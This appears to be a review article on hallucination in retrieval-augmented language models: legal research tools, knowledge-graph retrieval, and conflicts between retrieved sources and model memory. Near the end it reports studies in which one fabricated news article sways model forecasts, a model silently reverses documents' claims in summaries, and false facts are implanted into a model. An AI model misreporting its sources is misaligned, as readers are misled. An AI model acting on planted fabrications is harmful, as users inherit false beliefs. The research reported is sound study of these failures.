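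Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI left more questions unanswered. It searches a smaller library of articles by the company's own lawyers instead of the general body of case law, so it often had nothing suitable to answer from. When the tools gave direct answers, Lexis+ AI was accurate about 79% of the time and Ask Practical Law AI only about half the time.

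GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the queries, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three products did better, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Magesh and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstention and may have increased its errors. They also compared separate systems rather than one model with and without retrieval. Westlaw had more opportunities than Lexis+ AI to include something false because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

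These results are now out of date as a guide to particular products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) says the study appears to describe older versions, though the article also discusses alleged hallucinations from a tool apparently used after August 2025. HalluHard is a partial update, since Fan and colleagues took most of its legal questions from the earlier study. Two much newer models with web search still failed on about a third of their legal claims. But HalluHard counts claims instead of whole responses, and its models search the open web instead of a legal database, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much legal tools have improved. The results do suggest that legal questions remain difficult even for strong models with search.

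### Where retrieval helps and what still goes wrong

Premise 2 holds best when a document states the answer plainly and the model's weights are unlikely to contain it. This covers rare facts, as the SimpleQA and biography results show, and recent ones, since no model can recall an appointment made after its training ended. In Lewis and colleagues' index swap, an up-to-date index supplied the recent facts. Premise 2 also holds for private facts, such as the terms of a company's contracts. If the training text never contained them, a model without the documents can only guess or abstain.

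Search helps less when the model already knows the subject well, as with LongFact's questions about concepts, or when no single passage contains the answer. A legal question may depend on a series of decisions by several courts, and searching for similar wording does not identify which of them still applies. For example, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the standard for abortion law, although in 2022 the Supreme Court had overruled the case that established it.

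Many of the remaining errors occur after a successful search. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided. It also described a federal appeals court as having found a law unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Both cases were real and relevant, so confirming that they exist would not reveal the errors. Other answers include material that no source contains, such as a paragraph that Westlaw's tool attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules.

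A model can also repeat an error later in a conversation, because it reads its own earlier replies along with each new question. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones.

A model may also combine a retrieved fact with a false one. In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti asked three small open models (2 to 8 billion parameters) about the queen who launched the Danish royal yacht *Dannebrog*. They asked which other country she was queen of between 1918 and 1944. The answer is Iceland, which none of the models gave without retrieval. With retrieval, one answered correctly and another said Denmark. The third named the right queen and country, but dated her time as queen of Iceland to 1832–1863. One of the answers without retrieval gave the same dates for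 a different queen, so they probably came from a model's memory. These results are weak evidence of how often larger models make such mistakes. A user who checked only the queen and the country would find both correct, and might then trust the dates.

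## What a knowledge graph adds to plain text

Text retrieval works worst when no single passage contains the answer. A knowledge graph stores the connections between facts explicitly, so a program can follow them from one fact to the next. That ought to make structured knowledge good at supplying the facts that text search misses, as premise 2 requires. The results depend on how a system uses the graph and where the graph came from. People curate some graphs, such as Wikidata, fact by fact, and language models build others by extracting triples from a collection of documents. Developers use the name GraphRAG loosely for systems that retrieve from either kind.

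### Giving the model paths to read

The most common design retrieves part of the graph and puts it in the prompt. Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash describe one such system in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born. The model is given several candidate Wikidata nodes with short descriptions and chooses the one that matches the name. It then requests particular properties, such as place of birth, and repeats the process for each new entity. If the properties are not enough, it can write a SPARQL query or fetch a Wikipedia article. Finally, it answers from what it has collected.

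When a system adds triples from a knowledge graph to the prompt, the model can still ignore them, misread them or add to them. In one experiment with 80 questions, access to Wikidata raised the share of factual answers from 39% to 78% on the main automatic measure. But a separate check found that the retrieved material supported only 54 of 79 answers. The experiment didn't compare the graph with text retrieval. The system could also open Wikipedia, the main source of the reference answers, so the graph may not account for all of the improvement.

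### Restricting the answer to what the graph contains

A stricter design prevents the model from writing anything that is not in the graph, so it cannot invent a person, a town or a link. Before the model chooses each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a permitted name or path and sets the probability of all the others to zero. In the example graph from the first section, a path that starts at Ilse Marrow can continue only with "directs" or "born in". After "directs", it can continue only with "Corran Observatory".

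It can still choose the wrong path. Asked in which country Marrow was born, it could produce this:

```
Ilse Marrow → directs → Corran Observatory → located in → Hallin → part of → Vesmark
```

Every link is true and in the graph, but the links lead to Vesmark, the country where she works. The path that matches the question stops at Kessby, whose country is missing from the graph. The restriction makes this gap more harmful. Kessby is in Sundrey, and an unrestricted model might produce that answer from its training, but the restricted model cannot write "Sundrey" because the graph has no such node. Unless the program also permits "unknown", the model can only give a wrong answer. Adding the missing triple would make the right answer possible, but the model could still follow the path to Vesmark.

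In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) give an idea of how often this happens. They allowed Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, to answer only with nodes from the retrieved part of a graph or with "unknown". The table shows the results on three test sets, as shares of all nodes and "unknown" replies the model returned.

| Question set | Correct | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
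| WebQSP (questions people typed into a search engine) | 47.9% | 46.2% | 5.8% |
| ComplexWebQuestions (harder versions of these) | 21.7% | 55.1% | 23.1% |
| PUGG (Polish questions) | 24.9% | 62.9% | 12.2% |

Every wrong answer was a real node in the graph. Restricting the model to whole paths might work better than restricting it to nodes, because the model would have to choose a route through the graph. The table also somewhat overstates the errors, since the answer keys for the first two sets are unreliable.

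### Checking a finished answer

Alternatively, the system can let the model write freely and compare the result with the graph afterwards. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test what models know, and it involves many judgements. It asks a model for an overview of a person or thing that includes three facts from the graph, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A small language model picks out refusals. A program then compares the answer with a description of the subject, to catch answers about something else. Next, a language model rewrites each triple as a sentence, and a classifier judges whether the answer implies it. If the classifier finds no match, another language model looks for the fact, and a final step settles conflicts between the two. The comparison with the description agreed with human judges 79% of the time,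 and the check of individual facts agreed 88% of the time.

Passing such a check makes it likely that the answer agrees with the graph on those three facts. The check does not cover the rest of the text, so an answer could include an invented fourth fact and still get full marks. The scoring also treats honesty unevenly. A model gets one point out of three for declining the whole question, but nothing for admitting that it doesn't know one of the facts.

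KG-Guard is a small neural network that checks answers consisting of nodes. It reads the question and the retrieved graph, and learns to predict whether a proposed node is wrong. In the Marrow example, a useful clue would be that "directs" connects her to Vesmark. When Sawczyn and colleagues sent the flagged answers back to Llama-4-Scout for revision, the share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose by about 17 percentage points on each test set, for example from 42.8% to 60.4% on WebQSP. Llama-4-Scout was much worse than KG-Guard at finding the errors. On WebQSP, it scored below random guessing even with the graph in its prompt.

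KG-Guard was trained on the same kind of answer keys later used to grade it, so part of the gain may come from learning patterns peculiar to those keys. It also cannot recover an answer that the system never retrieved.

### A study of 510 complex questions

The most widely advertised comparison of graph and text retrieval in 2026 is *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wedge, Stutter and colleagues, 2026), from the National Innovation Centre for Data at Newcastle University. Neo4j, which sells a graph database, paid for the work, and the researchers state that the funding did not influence their design or findings. They tested GPT-5.4 on 510 questions that require facts from many Wikipedia articles. One question asks for every battle between the Dutch and the English in three wars, with the victor of each. The model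 answered from memory, with text search, or with text search and a set of graph tools. The researchers told it to say "unknown" if it could not find the information.

An automatic grader, Llama-4-Maverick, sorted the answers. The figures are medians of three runs, so a column need not add up to 510.

| | No retrieval | Text search | Text search and graph tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 174 | 59 | 145 |
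| Incomplete, nothing false | 86 | 32 | 59 |
| Some claims false | 80 | 15 | 48 |
| All claims false | 136 | 34 | 83 |
| Declined | 34 | 362 | 175 |

With the graph tools, about 131 answers contained a false claim, roughly 40% fewer than without retrieval but more than two and a half times as many as with text search alone. The number of fully correct answers rose by a similar factor over text search. Among the questions attempted, the share of answers with a false claim was about 35% with text search, 39% with the graph tools and 45% without retrieval. The graph tools therefore led the model to attempt more than twice as many questions as text search did, at about the same reliability.

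The ranking of the systems depends on how heavily one penalises errors. Wedge and colleagues award 1 point for a complete answer and half a point for an incomplete one, and deduct half a point or a full point for false claims. On this scale, the graph tools score 63, 80% more than text search's 35. On a stricter scale that deducts a full point for anything short of a perfect answer, text search scores higher, at −31 against −49 for the graph tools. By the counts in the table, the graph tools score higher only if the deduction for a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

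Neo4j's publicity overstates the study's results. Webber, the company's chief scientist, writes in *Independent study* that the graph system "successfully answered" over 65.3% of the questions, but that is the share it attempted. It gave fully correct answers to about 28% of the 510 questions. Neo4j's *Knowledge graphs for enterprise AI* says that agents using graphs "hallucinated less" than agents using vector search alone, which the counts contradict.

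The study also provides little evidence about graphs of facts. Its graph represents the structure of documents, with nodes for articles, sections, paragraphs and short fragments of text. In the text-only condition, the model could search for fragments and use a calculator. With the graph tools, it could also find an article by title, list its sections and read any of them. It rarely followed links between articles, and it never used the tool for finding the shortest path between two of them. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from being able to find an article and read it by section, which a developer could offer without a graph database. For example, with text search alone, the model missed some of the novels Hemingway wrote while living abroad and gave too low a total, but with the graph tools it gave the right number.

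Two other limits apply. Wikipedia was almost certainly in GPT-5.4's training data, which helps explain why the model gave the most correct answers without retrieval. People also checked few of the grader's decisions. When the grader scored the answers from memory on both scales, it marked 26 as fully correct on one scale and wrong on the other.

### A biomedical benchmark

Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, tested a model with five graphs that do contain facts, covering drugs, genes, diseases and the brain. They used 150 questions: 50 that need one link, 70 that need a chain of links, and 30 that need broader reasoning. They compared the model's answers from memory with the results when it translated the question into a formal query and a program ran that query on the graphs. The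 researchers have university affiliations and no stated tie to a software vendor, although two of them helped to build one of the graphs.

| Exactly right, without graph → with graph | One link | Chain of links | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92% → 95% | 80% → 88% | 78% → 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 88% → 90% | 68% → 72% | 65% → 70% |
| Llama 3 | 85% → 88% | 55% → 55% | 52% → 50% |
| Qwen | 83% → 86% | 54% → 54% | 50% → 48% |
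| BioGPT | 78% → 80% | 40% → 45% | 38% → 42% |

These are modest gains, especially since the reference answers came from running correct queries on the same graphs. A model with access to the graphs could get the reference answer by writing the right query, but often it could not write one. Of the queries written by BioGPT, a small model trained on biomedical text, 89% were valid but only 63% returned the right result. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 96% and 91%. A valid query can still retrieve the wrong information, just as a query that follows "directs" runs without error and returns Vesmark.

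Sarabadani and colleagues conclude that access to the graphs substantially reduces hallucination. They report rates of 7% (GPT-5.1) to 30% (BioGPT) without the graphs but do not tabulate the rates with them. They count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a claim that is not in the graph. This definition includes true claims that nobody has entered and misses errors such as a result copied from the wrong query. The benchmark has no text-retrieval condition, so it cannot show whether a graph works better than documents on the same subject.

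### Comparisons with text retrieval

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) made that comparison directly in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. The team, mainly from universities with some members at Meta and IBM, extracted graphs from the same documents that the text system searched, and used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to answer the questions. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with the reference answer, for the first two question sets, and the percentage of correct answers for the others. The last column covers questions that can't be answered from the documents, where the right response is to say so.

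| What the model receives | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG, all | MultiHop-RAG, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% | 96.0% |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5% | 97.3% |
| Passages found with the help of a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% | 85.7% |
| Details and summaries of a small part of the graph | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% | 80.1% |
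| Summaries of large parts of the graph | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% | 19.3% |

Triples alone did far worse than text. One reason is that only about 65% of the answer entities were in the extracted graphs. The better graph systems kept the original text or detailed summaries alongside the links. They gained two or three points over text retrieval on the two sets whose questions require several facts, and lost a little on Natural Questions, where one passage usually suffices. They helped most with questions about the order of events, where accuracy rose from about 31% to 50%.

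Graphs and text also succeed on partly different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of questions were answered correctly only with the graph system that uses details and local summaries, and 11.6% only with text. Giving a larger Llama model the material from both raised its accuracy by 6.4% over the best single method. But building the graph took 5,560 seconds, while indexing the text took 135 seconds.

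*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026), from New York University Shanghai, found much larger gains. Graphs beat text retrieval by an average of 27 points on questions that require several facts, and by 0.5 points on general ones. The comparison favours graphs because it used the best of five graph methods on each question set. The text system was also weak on HotpotQA, where it got only 19% right. Han and colleagues' text system scored 60 on the same set, and graphs had almost no advantage over it. The two teams used different models and measures, so the scores are not directly comparable. Fan, Xue and colleagues also had their text system search an entire copy of Wikipedia, which is harder than searching only the documents that belong to a test. The size of a graph's advantage seems to depend heavily on how good the competing text search is.

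The gap between graphs and text may also depend on the answering model. In one set of systems trained to search, moving from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters cut the average gap from 14.7 to 9.8 points. In a system without that training, moving from 7 billion to 32 billion cut it only from 7.8 to 7.2. The most capable models are much larger than these. Wedge and colleagues tested one, but not with a graph of facts.

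Some of the first reported gains came from flawed grading. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) re-examined three graph systems that earlier tests had graded by asking a language model which of two answers it preferred. Such judges favour longer answers and the answer they read first. When the researchers compared one system with itself, swapping the order of the answers could change the win rate by more than 30 points. One graph system, LightRAG, beat text retrieval by 72% to 28% under the old method. After the researchers presented answers in both orders and evened out their lengths, text retrieval came out slightly ahead of LightRAG, though another graph system kept a modest lead. These scores still measure only a judge's preference, and a judge may prefer an answer that is no more truthful.

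### Errors in the graph and in the answer keys

If a link is missing from the graph, retrieval does not find the fact, restricted generation cannot state it, and a checker cannot confirm it. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026) notes that systems that turn parts of a graph into prompts have the same gaps as the graph. Developers may also add gaps. To keep the retrieved portions small, Sawczyn and colleagues excluded every Wikidata node with more than 1,000 connections from the graph for their Polish questions, and a country could easily have that many.

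Errors in entity linking are harder to notice. Suppose Wikidata also had a violinist called Ilse Marrow, born in another town, and the system chose her node. Every triple it retrieved would be true, the path would exist, and a checker that made the same choice would approve the answer. The short descriptions in Alsayyed and colleagues' search results reduce this risk, but the language model still has to choose the right node.

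Automatic extraction introduces further mistakes. *A2RAG* (2026) observes that graphs built from text often record relationships but omit the qualifiers that determine whether a statement is correct. A document might say that Marrow directed the observatory until 2019, while the extracted triple says only that she directs it. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) traces other faults to extracting triples from each piece of text separately, which can leave the merged graph with statements that contradict each other or were true at different times. On a medical question set, graph systems found more of the necessary evidence than text retrieval did, but also much more irrelevant material.

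A correct triple can become false as well. If Marrow retires and nobody updates the graph, the system will keep naming her as director, with a real triple as its source. The entry is easy to correct once someone notices the error, but if the graph was extracted from documents, the old one may still be in the collection and produce the same triple again.

Faulty answer keys make all of this difficult to measure, because a system can lose marks for a correct answer or gain them by repeating an error in the graph. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports a manual inspection of more than 1,000 questions from 16 widely used sets. Only 52% of the sampled WebQSP items and 49% of those from ComplexWebQuestions were correct, and more than half of the sets were less than 60% correct. Some of the questions were also badly worded. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes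 Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) reports that questions generated from a graph's own links sometimes leave unclear which relation is meant, or add a condition, such as a person's gender, that the graph does not contain.

### An absent fact is unknown, not false

Knowledge graphs of this kind normally follow the open-world assumption, which means that a statement missing from the graph may be true or false. The closed-world assumption treats every missing statement as false. It suits a complete record, such as a flight's passenger list, where anyone not listed has no seat, but not a graph like Wikidata, which nobody expects to be complete. Dolci and colleagues point out that retrieval systems, and the tests developers use to evaluate them, often assume that the source contains everything needed for the answer.

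The difference matters for honesty because the two assumptions justify different statements. A SPARQL ASK query returns "true" if the graph contains a match and "false" if it does not. Suppose a model uses one to check whether Marrow was born in Sundrey. The result is "false" because the graph has no link from Kessby to Sundrey. If the model tells the user that she was not born there, it says something untrue, and with more certainty than the evidence supports. "I found no record of it" would be both accurate and honest. A checker makes the same mistake if it labels the true claim "Marrow was born in Sundrey" a hallucination. If the system then removes or "corrects" the claim, grounding has made the answer worse.

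Dolci and colleagues mention a checker called FLEEK that avoids part of this problem by sorting claims into supported, unsupported and questionable. KGHaluBench avoids it by looking for known facts in the answer instead of looking up every claim in the graph.

An empty result from a graph query could make a model more honest, since it clearly signals that the source lacks the fact. Text search rarely gives this signal because it nearly always returns the most similar passages it has. Han and colleagues' tests with unanswerable questions offer indirect evidence on whether models respond to missing information. Given only triples, the model correctly declined to answer 98.7% of the time, slightly more often than with text. Given summaries of large parts of the graph, it declined only 19.3% of the time, answering instead from the related material they contained. When Han and colleagues used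 a stronger model to extract the graph, overall accuracy rose from 71% to 75%, but correct refusals fell from 89% to 81%.

*Graph Based Document Intelligence* (Li and Wangidjaja) describes a small student project on insurance policies in which the graph system did better. In 60 cases, it never claimed coverage that the documents did not support, and it handled 10 of 11 trick questions correctly. When the collection contained no relevant policy, it returned "no such policy". This closed-world answer is right if the collection includes every policy the insurer has issued. Otherwise, the system should report only that it found none in these documents.

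These tests involve missing information in general, and a model might react differently to an explicitly empty query result. A developer can also take the decision away from the model. In Sarabadani and colleagues' pipeline, if the model fails to write a valid query, the program leaves the answer blank, so the model can't fill the gap from memory. The program could also handle a valid query that returns nothing, by telling the user that the graph has no record.

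## When the source and the model's memory disagree

Premise 3 is that a model weighs retrieved facts properly against its own memory. This matters when the two disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) studies context-memory conflict, in which information in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Retrieved documents can also contradict each other, and a model's memory can be inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the answer.

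Some conflicts are only apparent. *ReCon* (2026) sorts conflicting evidence by cause: a source is inaccurate, the facts have changed, or the same words refer to different things. In the last case, as with the two people called Ilse Marrow, both sources may be right.

### What a careful reasoner would answer

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a model working from memory gives A a probability of 70% and B, C and D 10% each. It then finds a source that is right 80% of the time on such questions and, when wrong, is equally likely to give any of the three wrong answers. The source gives B.

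Bayes' rule multiplies each answer's probability from memory by the chance that the source would give B if that answer were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Answer | From memory | Chance that the source gives B | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 6.7% | 0.047 | 33% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 0.080 | 57% |
| C | 10% | 6.7% | 0.007 | 5% |
| D | 10% | 6.7% | 0.007 | 5% |

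B is now the best answer, but it still has a 43% chance of being wrong. An honest reply would name B because the evidence for it is better, but would also express doubt and mention that the model's memory favoured A. Stating B flatly would exaggerate the model's confidence.

In this symmetrical example, the model should accept the source's answer whenever the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model had been 90% sure of A, A would still be more likely, at about 66%. A second source that independently gave B would raise the probability of B from 57% to 94%, while a page that copied the first source would not change it. How the model should weigh the answers therefore depends on how sure it is, how reliable the sources are and whether they are independent.

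### False documents against correct memories

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models wrongly follow a document and how often they wrongly keep their own answer. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and altered the answers in the accompanying documents. When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and the memory was wrong, each model kept its own answer only about 4% of the time.

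The models were more likely to abandon an answer when their confidence in it was low, as Bayes' rule requires. They were also less likely to accept implausible values. From memory, GPT-4o gave 20 milligrams as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation; the correct figure was 30. It still answered 20 when the document had 3, 12 or 300, but it accepted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45, even though 45 is 50% above the correct maximum.

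These rates don't prove that the models weighed the evidence badly. Wu and colleagues had altered most of the documents, but the models had no way to determine that. If the documents people supply are nearly always accurate, a model should usually follow them.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer models on up to 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each prompt included one confident false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

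| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Most models were more resistant to a contradicting source when they had already answered the question, especially on well-known facts. But when the prompt only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it abandoned right and wrong answers at almost the same rate (98.2% and 98.3%). Of the five models, only Llama kept correct answers clearly more often than incorrect ones.

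A model that follows an unsourced sentence 98% of the time either treats it as nearly infallible or takes it as something the user wants assumed. The last column supports the second explanation for the three commercial models, which returned to their own answers about 90% of the time when the instruction also warned that the document might contain errors. The knowledge was still available, so deferring to the document is a default that a developer can change.

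Telling a model to answer from memory may not stop a more persuasive document from changing its answer. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this instruction but also showed it a passage. It was 89.2% accurate when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted its memory implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. They used whole passages instead of single sentences, and questions with more than one defensible answer, which probably made the models easier to sway.

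The quality of the document also explains why early studies disagreed. According to Jeripity Venkata, a 2021 experiment replaced only the correct name in a passage, and models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. A later experiment used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

### Correct documents against outdated memories

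Models still ignore correct documents, though less often than before. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. On 8 August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. The model searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said that Chriss was the CEO.

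Such errors were uncommon. With its own web search, Luna correctly answered 93.5% of the direct questions it didn't decline. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-model set-ups identical search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when they were based only on the short extracts in the results list, compared with 1.3% when a model opened a page and cited it.

The researchers also tested claims about which club a sportsperson played for. When Gemma 4 had to find the right page itself, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims. When the page was in the prompt, it endorsed none, so its errors came from not having opened the page. The much smaller Qwen3-8B still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16, so it also did not always follow the page when given it.

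*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the strongest predictor of a model resisting a contrary document is that the fact is changeable or disputed. This may lead models to reject recent sources that should usually override their memory, which is likely to be out of date for facts that change over time. Jeripity Venkata did not find this effect, but tested mainly stable facts, for which popularity mattered more.

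### Whether search agents correct their own errors

A model's earlier answer in a conversation can also compete with the evidence. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested this with hard questions that require facts from several documents. They recorded wrong answers that each model gave from memory, then put one back into the conversation before the model answered again. They presented it either as the model's own confident answer or as the claim of a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation.

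In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models passages that contained the right answer instead of letting them search. They then compared accuracy with and without the earlier mistake in the conversation.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Model's own confident answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
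| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the four models corrected their mistake almost as well as if they had never made it, but Nemotron often repeated it. When the user insisted, gpt-oss more often gave up a correct answer by abstaining than by agreeing with the user. The request for confirmation may have caused this, since the user's message differed from the model's own answer in wording as well as speaker.

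A wrong answer earlier in the conversation had more influence when the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the correct answer. Gemma abstained on 383 of these questions when its earlier mistake was left out of the conversation. When the mistake was included as a confident answer, Gemma repeated it on 160 of them.

Models also failed in other ways when they had to search. Even when the researchers placed the right page at the top of the first results, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. Giving the models the decisive passage instead of an unhelpful one raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. But in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start, kept searching until it reached its limit, and gave no answer. These search tests used only about 25 questions per model, so the percentages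 are rough.

### Copying and recall inside the model

When a language model chooses its next word, components called attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text, while feed-forward layers can add facts stored in the model's weights. Jeripity Venkata summarises research that found "context heads", which mainly carry outside evidence, and "memory heads", which mainly support recall. According to the same review, a model can fail to use a retrieved fact either because the heads that copy it don't retain it or because the feed-forward layers overwrite it with a remembered one.

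Intervening on a single head, such as by suppressing a memory head, is an unreliable way to control whether a model follows its source or its memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that the heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

Walters and colleagues traced the competition layer by layer, using two methods that convert a model's intermediate activity into scores for possible next words. They told each model that the footballer Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle, then gave it a current page naming Barcelona. In cases like this where the model still answered with the old club, the new club ranked higher in some of the upper layers of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, but the old club overtook it in the last ones. In Gemma 4, the old club stayed ahead. The page had influenced the computation even though the answer didn't reflect it. These are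 correlations, and the models could have copied the old club from the prompt instead of recalling it.

A model's memory can also affect how well it reads a document, even when that memory doesn't supply the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real details in documents with fictitious ones and found that models did worse on the altered versions. When the small model OLMo-3 7B-Think got a reasoning question about an altered document wrong, it gave the original, real-world answer only about 1% of the time. Models therefore seem to reason better about familiar material, but their errors on unfamiliar versions rarely come from reciting what they remember.

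When a model repeats a false claim from a document, its honesty depends partly on whether it believes the claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in its internal activity. The signal for these words was stronger than when the prompt contained no false fact. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source, which is more honest than asserting the fact without attribution. The study tested only this one small model. The signs of disbelief largely disappeared after the researchers trained it to treat such facts as its own knowledge.

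### How a source's error becomes the model's

A model that follows its sources faithfully also repeats their mistakes. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly from memory, a source is right on 90, and their errors are independent. If the model always follows the source, its errors fall from 30 to 10. The source corrects 27 of the 30 but introduces 7 new ones, on questions the model would have got right. All 10 errors now come from the source, and every other model that always follows it will make the same ones.

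Outdated pages cause many such errors. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collected real Google results for 458 questions, many chosen because they were likely to produce conflicts. Experts found that 62 questions had conflicts due to outdated information and only 5 due to misinformation.

Strong models also struggle when real pages conflict. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested search-augmented models on 144 questions whose answers change over time. GPT-5.4 got 70.1% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6%. The models' main problem was that other pages misled them even after they had retrieved the right evidence. Hu and colleagues then tested the smaller GPT-5.4-mini with fixed sets of documents.

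| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question added | 55.6% |
| Republished old pages and fabricated pages added too | 43.1% |
| The same mixture with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

In one example about Album of the Year awards, an older page lists two people tied at four wins, and a newer one names Taylor Swift but counts only artists. Choosing the newer page would give the wrong answer.

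The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. Swapping the dates between correct and misleading pages, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the addresses lowered it by 23.6. Such details are useful evidence of reliability but easy to fake. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to judge each document before answering raised its accuracy on the mixture with visible addresses from 43.1% to 57.6%. The same method lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%.

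Models take some account of who provides information. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. Most preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. In the four-answer example, a model influenced by repetition would count a copied page as independent evidence.

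People can also plant false sources deliberately. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that one fabricated news article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that opposed it across frontier models. The models could not reliably tell the fabricated article from genuine news. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes a case in which fabricated evidence strengthened GPT-5's belief in misinformation and also changed its later recommendations.

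Premise 3 therefore holds only in part. Current models usually accept a correct document, which accounts for much of grounding's benefit. But they give too little weight to the source's reliability, and the best-known commercial models often abandon correct memories as readily as incorrect ones.

### Following the source or falling back on memory

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) distinguishes methods that make a model follow the supplied context from methods that protect its memory against misinformation. It argues that current methods remain biased towards either the context or the memory.

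Those who favour following the source can point out that a document is easier to correct than a model's weights, and that only a document can supply private facts or information about events after training. For some tasks, the model's opinion is also irrelevant. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's reported symptoms needs to know what the patient reported, even if it conflicts with medical knowledge.

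Models can misreport a source that contradicts their beliefs. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with what models believe, and asked for summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 66.7% of the documents that disagreed with those beliefs, 32.3 percentage points fewer than of those that agreed. On documents that touched on safety, one version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the claim without any warning 46.9% of the time.

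Zahraei and colleagues count an open refusal as unfaithful, although it doesn't mislead the reader. Claude often refused but reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases, so its overall score overstates how deceptive it was. The researchers accept a faithful summary with a clearly separate disclaimer, so a model can report a claim without endorsing it.

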